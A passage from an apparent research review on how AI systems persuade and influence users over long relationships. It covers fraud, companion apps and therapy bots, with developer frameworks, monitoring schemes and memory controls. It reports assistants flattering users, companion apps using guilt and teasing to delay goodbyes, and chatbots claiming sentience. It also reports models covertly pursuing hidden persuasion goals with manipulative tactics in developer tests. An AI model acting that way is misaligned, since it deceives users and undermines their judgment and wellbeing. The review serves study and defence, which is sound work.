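It is also unclear whether users grow more suspicious of an AI system over time or come to rely on it out of habit. Persuasion knowledge grows with experience, so after two months the owner might notice that her conversations end with wages more often than she would expect. But noticing a slant takes attention, and a long run of useful answers gives her less reason to look for one. In the month-long experiment on fake news, Rani and colleagues saw signs that participants were becoming more dependent on the chatbot rather than more suspicious of it.

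Many assistants give way when a user pushes back. Tomaino's findings also suggest that users who often see this may decide an AI can be persuaded after all, and argue with it more. A sycophantic assistant could therefore make its users harder to persuade, while one that politely holds its position could confirm their belief that arguing is pointless. Researchers could test this by measuring how much people argue with each kind of assistant in the first and eighth weeks.

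### When resistance blocks a good argument

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning made people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. The chatbot was told to remain truthful as it argued against beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up the belief completely. After the strongest warning, 22.1% did, a difference of about one person in eight. The warning also made people slightly less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

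Even an unfair accusation of bias can have this effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that American politicians increasingly portray chatbots as politically aligned. A politician who wants supporters to keep a false belief could weaken an accurate correction in advance by calling the chatbot partisan.

People's spontaneous resistance also doesn't reliably single out bad arguments. In the experiments above, its triggers included disagreement, a rival party and too much repetition, none of which shows that a claim is false. The bakery owner may not resist a misleading argument at all if it supports their existing view.

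A simple calculation shows why general distrust is a poor remedy. Suppose the assistant makes 100 claims over two months, 80 sound and 20 misleading. The owner gains 1 unit by accepting a sound claim and loses 2 by accepting a misleading one.

| How she responds | Sound claims accepted | Misleading claims accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of everything | 48 | 12 | 24 |
| Accepts 30% of everything | 24 | 6 | 12 |
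| Accepts 60% of sound claims, 30% of misleading ones | 48 | 6 | 36 |

In general, if she accepts a share *a* of all claims, her net gain is

a × (G − H)

where G is what she would gain by accepting every sound claim and H is what she would lose by accepting every misleading one. Lowering *a* helps only if H is larger than G, and in that case she would do better still to ignore the assistant altogether. With an assistant that is useful on balance, distrusting everything equally leaves her worse off. She benefits from a warning only if it makes her reject more of the misleading claims without giving up too many sound ones.

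Orchinik and Rand found encouraging but incomplete evidence that a warning can help people reject an AI's bad arguments without also rejecting its good ones. Their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still reject good and bad arguments alike. The experiments couldn't show whether warned participants had become better judges of arguments or just harder to persuade, because the chatbots argued about contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

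Researchers could test a warning about persuasion by giving it to users of two assistants, one that presents the evidence fairly and one that leaves out half of it. A good warning would greatly reduce the second assistant's influence but hardly change the first's. Repeating the comparison after two months would show whether people had learned from the warning to ask what was missing or had gone back to accepting whatever they read.

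## Harms and benefits of persuasion within a long relationship

A system that remembers people and has their trust could help them give up smoking or persuade them to hand over their savings. Four questions help distinguish these cases: who sets the goal, whether the user knows about it, whether the user can stop using the system, and what researchers have measured. Stopping tends to get harder with time. After a year, the bakery owner could still close her account in a minute, but she would lose an assistant that has information about her suppliers, staff and oven.

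| Case | Who sets the goal? | Does the user know it? | Can the user leave? | Longest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship fraud | Criminals | No | Yes, but attachment makes it hard | 7 days |
| Companion app that delays goodbyes | The company | Sometimes | Yes | One session |
| Selling inside an assistant | The company or a paying seller | Often not | Yes, at the cost of what it remembers | One session |
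| Political influence by an assistant's owner | The owner | No | Yes, if they notice and have an alternative | 8 weeks |
| Delusions in intensive use | Usually nobody | There may be no goal to know | Yes, but illness can make it hard | Chat logs and medical records |
| Exercise coaching | Usually the user | Yes | Yes | About a month |
| Therapy chatbot | The user and clinicians | Yes | Yes | 8 weeks |
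| Correcting false beliefs | Researchers or the developer | Not always | Yes | 2 months after one conversation |
| Reducing political hostility | Researchers or a public body | Not always | Yes | 1 month after one conversation |

### Fraud that begins with friendship

In relationship fraud, criminals befriend or court someone for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to write the messages. In one group of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned daily use of ChatGPT, mostly to polish, translate or draft messages. None described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said forced labour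 was still cheaper.

The researchers also tested whether an AI could build the trust itself. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with a human and an AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The sample was small, but participants trusted the AI more (p = 0.007), and 46% (about ten people) did what it asked, compared with 18% (about four) for the human.

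The gap between the two partners is hard to interpret. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had six hours of training, much less practice than an experienced fraudster has. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest, and those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than those who left.

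The experiment also can't show that the week of friendship mattered, because nobody received the request on the first day. To measure what a longer relationship adds, researchers would have to vary the number of days before the request. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when someone tries to end a conversation. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

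Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 37.4% of the goodbyes, for example by protesting that the user was leaving too soon or by claiming to need them. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this, and including it lowers the overall rate to about 31%. Flourish is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. A companion app can therefore respond to goodbyes without manipulation, but one example isn't enough to tell whether Flourish's purpose, its finances or something else explains the difference.

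In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply and measured how much longer people stayed. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies, except that the neutral reply was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the conversation | Intention to quit (0–100) |
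|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |

The teasing reply was the most effective and annoyed people least, so a company that monitored only complaints would notice the pleading replies but miss the teasing ones.

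The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and the harsher replies made some angry enough to write back. Guilt did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

Chatting for fifteen minutes beforehand instead of five made no detectable difference to how well the hint worked. This suggests that the tactic doesn't need a relationship, but ten extra minutes are a poor test of what months would add. Guilt might have a stronger effect on someone who has confided in a companion for a year. Hints might also arouse less curiosity after many goodbyes, especially if they usually lead to something dull.

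### Selling to someone the assistant knows

An assistant that remembers a bakery owner's two oven breakdowns this winter can recommend a new oven just when she needs one. This helps her if the oven suits her, but the assistant may recommend a worse one if the manufacturer pays the assistant's company a commission. The company would then be pursuing its own goal alongside her goal of finding an oven.

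The risk of losing customers gives a company some reason to be honest. Suppose the owner pays £20 a month for the assistant and would otherwise keep it for two more years, which is worth £480 to the company. In the shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 14.6% of participants noticed a bias when the chatbot had instructions to conceal its intent. If the same share of users noticed a slanted recommendation and all of them left, it would cost the company an average of

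0.146 × £480 ≈ £70

Any commission above £70 would make the slant profitable, and the commission on an oven could easily be higher.

Over a long relationship, users have more chances to notice slanted recommendations. If users had an independent 14.6% chance of noticing each of eight slanted recommendations, about 72% would notice at least one (1 − 0.854⁸). But the chances are probably not independent, because someone who misses the first slant because she trusts the assistant is likely to miss the next one for the same reason. The shopping experiment covered only single conversations, so how noticing changes over months is unknown.

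### Slow political influence by an assistant's owner

The owner of a widely used assistant could slant its answers for all its users at once. Users who didn't notice would have no reason to leave. The best evidence on how much this would change opinions is Kalla's field experiment, in which eight weeks of covert arguments moved them by about 1 point.

Competition would limit the effect on a country as a whole. Suppose one assistant serves 60% of adults and moves them 1 point towards a policy, while a rival serves 30% and moves them 1 point away from it. The average opinion then moves by

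0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points

If the rival stayed neutral, the average would move by 0.6 points. The same slant is therefore more dangerous where one company or government controls most of the assistants people use.

Kalla's chatbot argued for a position, but a chatbot's owner could also have it leave out information. If an assistant never mentioned a minister's scandal, users would have no argument to dispute and little chance of noticing the omission. Omission might work better than arguing with people who already know about the scandal, but it might work worse if users hear about the scandal elsewhere. An experiment on covert argument can't show whether omission is more effective.

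Secret political influence can wrong people even when it fails. If the bakery owner learned that her assistant had spent a year trying to change her vote, she could reasonably object, although she had voted as she always did.

### Delusions in intensive use

A *delusion* is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite contrary evidence. Some people have developed delusions, or become more convinced of them, during long periods of chatbot use. Usually nobody has told the chatbot to promote the belief, and much of its content comes from the user.

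*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed affection or romantic interest. The chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

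These logs show what can happen in severe cases, but they can't show how common such cases are or what caused them. The participants volunteered, many through a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. There was also no comparison group. Chatbots might be sycophantic nearly as often with ordinary users, in which case sycophancy alone would not explain why these 19 people came to harm. Affection might prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in them might express more affection.

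In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the medical records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had reportedly worsened with chatbot use. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions and hallucinations.

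The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and it seemed to have brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 (18%) in a group of patients with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed harmless. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, when a belief is still forming. But people in a first episode may also be more likely to discuss strange new ideas with a chatbot, and clinicians meeting a patient for the first time may ask more about recent changes.

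The true number could be much higher than 28, because the search found only cases in which a clinician had recorded the chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues say that their rate converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's counts users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause, while the hospital's counts patients over more than three years whose chatbot use seemed to make them worse. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* puts OpenAI's figure at 560,000 people a week and notes that the estimate has not been peer-reviewed.

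The timing of the cases is also weak evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was sycophantic, and 24 of the 28 cases date from after its release. But that period makes up 57% of the months the researchers searched, and many more people were using chatbots by then. Clinicians had also heard more about the problem and may have been more likely to record it.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the harm arises when a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's flattery and false statements, which would explain why most users aren't harmed in this way. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, cautions that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

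Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, but they could learn from changes that companies make anyway. If a company introduced a less sycophantic model to randomly chosen accounts first, researchers could check whether signs of delusion differed between those accounts and the rest. A difference would be good evidence that the model's behaviour affects delusions.

### How often conversations weaken users' judgment

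Most users are not close to a psychotic episode, but an assistant can still distort their beliefs or take over decisions they would rather make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude rated the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

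The study looked for three risks: that a user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values. False belief was the most common severe risk, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). It usually came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already believed, and only rarely from invented facts. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of these risks at a moderate or severe level, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

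Most of these figures describe potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, of having acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant wrote, and regretted it immediately. The true rates are probably higher, because users may never return to say what happened.

The researchers looked at single conversations and did not follow users over time, so the rates reveal little about what happens to one person over a year. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year. If the severe risk of false belief were spread evenly, about 32% of users would encounter it at least once:

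1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.32

If the same few users got bad answers in every conversation, only 0.076% of users would be affected. If the risk were spread evenly, many people would get an occasional bad answer. The concentrated pattern is closer to the delusion cases and would call for finding and helping those users.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it.

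The share of risky conversations in that set rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Possible causes include changes in Claude, in its users, in what they are willing to discuss and in which conversations they choose to rate.

### Coaching and therapy

Using a relationship to change someone's habits is an old idea in computing. In 2005 the computer scientists Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard reported an experiment in which 101 people were asked to talk to an on-screen exercise adviser every day for a month. One version made small talk, showed concern and referred to earlier conversations, while another kept to the task. People liked and trusted the sociable version more and were keener to keep working with it, but these results don't show that they exercised more.

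Evidence on exercise itself is limited. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* describes a 2025 pilot trial with 36 patients in which users of a relational chatbot were more active than a control group. A pilot this small is mainly useful for testing whether a larger trial would be practical.

The evidence on therapy chatbots is better. Therapy is persuasion in the broad sense, but the patient has asked for the change. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot or to wait. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average,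 they used it for about six hours and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate their bond with their therapist.

Depression scores fell by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 points in the waiting group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Therabot therefore accounted for about 3.5 points of the improvement, and the benefit was still present after eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% fall in symptoms among people with depression, but this is measured from their own starting point, and many would have improved somewhat without Therabot, as the waiting group did.

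The trial tested a chatbot under human supervision. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Heinz told Dartmouth that no system of this kind was ready to work in mental health care without supervision.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people who are waiting get no attention and may expect not to improve. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a harder comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments only. The ChatGPT group matters because some of the benefit of a therapy chatbot may come from writing about problems and getting a considerate answer, whatever the method of therapy.

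The results also differ by condition. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. They reduced depression by 0.40 SD across ten studies but had almost no effect on anxiety across eight (0.03 SD, which could be chance).

None of these trials shows that the relationship produced the improvement. Feeling close to a therapy chatbot may help people get better, but getting better may also make them feel closer to it. Researchers could compare a warm version with a plain one that teaches the same techniques, much as Bickmore and Picard did, but measure symptoms as well as liking.

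### Correcting beliefs and reducing hostility

The persuasive ability that could support a delusion can also weaken a false belief. In the DebunkBot experiments, a single conversation did this, and the change lasted two months. But in the experiment by Rani and colleagues, a month of repeated corrections did not make people better at judging news on their own.

Researchers have also tried to use AI to reduce political polarisation. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans each talk to a chatbot for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. One version of the chatbot tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. It reduced polarisation, measured as distance from the middle, by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and the effect was still significant a month later.

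Walter disguised the later survey by using a different account name, a new layout and unrelated questions, so participants had little reason to repeat an answer to please him. About 70% of participants took it. But the control chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their views, so part of the 20-point difference could come from the control group becoming more entrenched.

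A second experiment, with 838 people, compared AI with human persuaders and a written list of arguments about immigration. All three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points from the starting level, with no significant difference between them. The experiment had no untreated group and excluded people who began in the middle. Chance alone tends to move some people with more extreme answers closer to the middle when they are asked again, so the true effects may be smaller.

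People's views can also become more moderate without their hostility toward opponents falling much. In the first experiment, people said they understood their opponents better, but most measures of hostility barely changed. In the second, none of the three approaches significantly changed how much money people gave to someone who disagreed with them. Conversations over several months might do more, but Walter tested only single conversations.

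Even when persuasion serves a good cause, it is still unclear who should choose the goal. Walter told the human persuaders not to reveal that they wanted to move people towards the middle. A public body that did the same through an everyday assistant would be deciding for its users that the middle is the right position, even though on some questions one side is correct.

### When the user gives up the goal

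Suppose that in January the bakery owner asks her assistant to get her ready for a half marathon in October. She warns it that she will make excuses and asks it not to accept them. Whenever she wants to skip a run, it reminds her of her father's heart attack, and she goes. In June her daughter comes home for the summer, and the owner decides she would rather spend evenings with her than train. Did the assistant do anything wrong in the spring, and should it argue with her now?

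On a consent-based account, the spring reminders were acceptable because she asked for them, while a secret campaign about wages is wrong because she never agreed to it. She agreed to pressure, but perhaps not to the assistant using her father's illness, which she had mentioned months earlier while asking about a hospital visit. Her consent would also do less to justify the pressure if the assistant had talked her into entering the race in order to sell her a training plan.

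Her refusal in June is harder for this account to handle. If her January request for help still counts, the assistant may keep pushing someone who wants to stop. But she made that request because she expected to refuse, and if any refusal cancels it, the assistant could never have persuaded her to run in February, when she also said she didn't want to.

Another account requires the assistant to give her reasons that she can inspect. It could tell her what regular running does for the heart, which she could check before deciding. This rules out lies and invented deadlines. But it also seems to rule out cheering her on or counting how many weeks she has kept going, which are not reasons but which she may want. She also will not always inspect the reasons she is given. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.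 At two minutes each, she would need more than an hour to check them.

Requiring the assistant to give reasons she can inspect doesn't settle what it should do in June either. Every evening until October, it could give her excellent reasons to keep running. The series of messages could wear her down even if each one met the requirement.

On a third account, the influence is justified if she later endorses it, for example if she finishes the race and is glad that the assistant ignored her excuses. This explains why people thank a strict coach. But the assistant can't know in February what she will think in October. Her later judgment also depends on luck, since a knee injury in September could make her regret advice that was sound when she got it.

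A more serious problem is that persuasion can make people approve of having been persuaded. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, most users who adopted a false belief went on believing it and expressed no regret. If users' approval were enough to justify persuasion, the most thorough manipulation would be the easiest to justify, because its victims would approve of it.

Sharma and colleagues try to avoid this by appealing to a person's own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. They accept deference as long as it doesn't lead someone to act against those values. On this view, the owner's values may not have changed between January and June. She cared about her health and her family in both months, and her daughter's return changed what those values required. This is a good reason for the assistant to ask what has changed before it argues. But appealing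 to values can't settle every case, because an assistant can't observe them directly. It might mistake its guess about her values for the values themselves and overrule what she says she wants.

The three accounts are more useful together because each covers something the others miss. Consent can settle whether the coaching starts and which methods are allowed. Requiring inspectable reasons limits what the assistant may say during it. Her later endorsement is a useful check if she gives it when the assistant is not influencing her.

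In January, for example, the owner and the assistant could agree on how she may quit. Skipping one run would not count as quitting, but she could end the plan by saying so twice, a week apart, and the assistant would not mention running in between. The week's wait would help distinguish a tired evening from a change of mind, and the assistant would not have to decide which it was. Some people would quit under this rule and later regret it. That seems acceptable, because the alternative is an assistant that can hold people to a goal for as long as it can keep persuading them.

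## Tests, product controls and laws

The bakery owner could agree on rules for quitting if the assistant coached her openly, but not if it concealed its aim. Protection against hidden persuasion has to come from the developer, the product's settings or the law. Each safeguard acts on a different part of long-term persuasion, and some work only within one session.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Does it work across sessions? |
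|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Persuasive ability | Not if they stop after one conversation |
| Comparing one user's conversations over weeks | Planning and exposure | Yes |
| Editing or switching off memory | Memory | Yes, if every stored copy goes |
| Memory-free answers on contested subjects | Memory | Yes, if the system recognises the subject |
| Telling users about past mistakes | Trust | Probably, but the evidence comes from one sitting |
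| Warnings about one-sided evidence | Resistance | Unknown |
| Break reminders | Exposure | Only if they count total use |
| Keeping advertising out of advice | Exposure and planning | Yes, if it covers training too |

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google added manipulation to the severe risks it checks for (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

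The threshold covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", so slow change over many sessions could count. But a slant that moved millions of people by one point might not cause severe harm. The framework has a second, lower threshold for significant but not severe harm from some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, but no such threshold for manipulation.

If a model reached the manipulation threshold, Google would have to make a documented case that releasing it was safe. It would also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google doesn't recommend stricter security, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and society may be able to defend itself. That is a reasonable argument about theft, but slow harm is also harder to notice,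 so monitoring after release matters more. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

### What Google DeepMind's tests measure

The most detailed account of a developer's manipulation tests comes from Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements, and each followed the same steps:

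1. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Some talked with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that favoured one side.
3. Participants gave their opinion again.
4. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a donation or a supplement trial.
5. The researchers told them that the petitions, funds and supplements were invented.

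The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. For one group, its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

In the policy studies, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less opinion change, but the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

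A safeguard that counts manipulative phrases can miss other ways of influencing someone. For example, a bakery owner's assistant could avoid all of those phrases and still change her mind by choosing which facts to mention. Counting the phrases is still worthwhile, because an attempt to manipulate someone can wrong them even if it fails.

The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where one version strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually persuasive. Responses in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested a model on only one subject in one country would therefore learn little about its effects on other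 subjects elsewhere.

Each study measured one conversation. The control group also read one-sided material, so the comparison shows what the chatbot added to the effect of that material and probably understates the chatbot's total effect.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four categories to track. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

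OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the persuasion category. A risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy to qualify for tracking. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

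Slow influence fits these criteria especially badly, because its effects are not immediate and a company can correct a slant once someone finds it. But the result of an election is hard to reverse, so a slant that built up for months before a close vote might meet the last criterion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejected OpenAI's reasoning, arguing that the need for a societal response does not excuse the developer from acting.

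OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers it. OpenAI sets levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and it does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

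That framework's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, most of which involve someone misusing the model. Its definition of manipulation is broad enough to include an assistant that slowly influences its own users, but a team looking for coordinated campaigns could easily miss this.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported reasons related to cyberattacks and security, not persuasion. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

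OpenAI updated its rules for model behaviour on 29 October. Under the new rules, models should be honest and help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI says current models do not yet fully follow them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The rules apply in principle to every session, but checking whether a model follows them over eight weeks would take an eight-week test.

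Neither company's framework describes such a test. Developers could run one, since OpenAI has already run a four-week trial with MIT. However, that trial did not measure whether ChatGPT changed anyone's opinions.

### Monitoring conversations over weeks

A provider already has the records it would need to look for gradual persuasion. It could do so in four steps:

1. A language model labels each answer on a contested subject with the topic, the side it favours and whether the user or the assistant raised the subject.
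2. The provider stores the labels and dates without the text.
3. Software looks for users whose answers keep favouring the same side, or whose assistant keeps raising the same subject.
4. Reviewers investigate the most suspicious cases, with the user's permission to read the conversations.

The labels would show that all eight of the bakery owner's conversations about wages favoured the same policy and that the assistant had raised it in six of them, even though each conversation might look harmless on its own.

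Most alarms would be false, because real campaigns are rare and some users would get one-sided answers by chance. Suppose 10 million people each receive eight answers about the minimum wage over two months. Each answer from a fair assistant is equally likely to favour either side, whatever the other answers favour. A hidden campaign targets 1,000 of these people, and 90% of the answers they receive favour its side.

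If the provider flags everyone whose eight answers all favour the same side, the chance of flagging someone outside the campaign is

2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.78%

That produces about 78,000 false alarms. The rule also flags 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the targets, or 430 people, so about one alarm in 180 is real.

Waiting for 20 answers and flagging anyone with at least 18 on the same side works much better, but at the same rate of use it takes five months. The advantage also depends on the answers being independent, which they often won't be. For example, an employer worried about costs may keep asking questions whose honest answers favour the same side. The last row of the table shows the result if 1% of users ask such questions and 90% of the answers they get favour one side.

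| Rule | False alarms | Targets caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 answers on the same side | 78,000 | 430 | 1 in 180 |
| 18 of 20 on the same side | 4,000 | 677 | 1 in 7 |
| 18 of 20, with 1% of users asking one-sided questions | 72,000 | 677 | 1 in 107 |

A provider could remove many of these false alarms by asking the assistant the same question from a new account with no memory. If that answer favours the same side, the question is probably the reason. But this check would miss a slant that the model has with everyone, because both answers would share it.

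To find a general slant, the provider doesn't need to follow anyone. In a random sample of 10,000 answers, the share favouring one side has a standard error of half a percentage point:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005

A shift from 50% to 52% would therefore be easy to detect. Deciding what share would be fair is harder. Answers about whether vaccines cause autism should nearly all favour one side, because the evidence does. A sudden change in the share after a model update would be more informative than the share itself, if the evidence and the users' questions had stayed the same.

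Monitoring individual users poses a serious privacy risk. A record of someone's political questions, even without the text, can reveal their political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. A log of the arguments the bakery owner heard and how she responded would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to persuade her. The provider could reduce the risk by keeping the labels on her device, deleting them after a few months and never giving the assistant access to them.

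A provider that deliberately slants its assistant has no reason to report itself, so outsiders need to check too. Princeton's study, which compared the answers ChatGPT gave through real users' accounts, is a good template. Repeating it every month with the same users would show whether a slant was growing.

### Memory controls

A user can stop an assistant from basing arguments on a stored fact, in the current session or later ones, only if deleting the fact removes every copy, including any memory saved from a chat the user has since deleted. A product could offer a single button that removes a fact from the summary, the saved memories and the past chats. Researchers could test the button by asking questions in later sessions whose answers would change if the assistant still had the fact.

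Letting users view saved memories gives them limited protection, because the list doesn't show how the assistant uses them. "Best baker left for a competitor who pays more" looks harmless, but a user can't tell from the list that the assistant has used it in three arguments for higher wages. A more useful control would show, beside each answer, which memories the assistant used. Some users would ignore this after a few days, but someone who wondered why wages kept coming up could look back and find out.

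Switching memory off protects people more completely, but they then have to repeat background information in every session. It also doesn't remove any slant that came from training. Since memory slanted ChatGPT's political answers only slightly in the Princeton comparison, switching it off would make little difference for most users. It would help more if an assistant were using what it remembered to persuade them.

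One compromise is for an assistant to use memory for everyday tasks but not for answers on contested subjects. Questions about election candidates are easy to recognise. The job advertisement is harder to recognise as contested, because the owner asked for help with hiring and the assistant turned the answer into a case for higher wages. Leaving memory out whenever pay comes up would cover this case, but it would also make the hiring advice worse. No experiment has shown whether people's opinions change less over several weeks when an assistant answers political questions without memory.

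### Reminders, corrections and advertising

Many break reminders depend on the length of one session. A user who has 40 ten-minute sessions in two months spends nearly seven hours with an assistant but never sees a reminder set for three hours in one session. She would see a reminder based on total use, but it isn't clear whether it would help, because the trial by MIT and OpenAI found only a correlation between longer use and dependence.

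A monthly summary might be more useful. It could show that the assistant had brought up wages in six conversations and the owner in two, which would help her notice a pattern that is hard to see in a single session. It could also make an honest assistant look suspicious if pay really was the cause of her hiring problems.

Products could also reduce misplaced trust by telling users when an earlier answer turns out to be wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, seeing the correct answers made people much less likely to follow a model that had always been wrong. An assistant with memory could send such a correction weeks later. That would work for tax rules and oven repairs, but questions about what a government should do often have no agreed answer.

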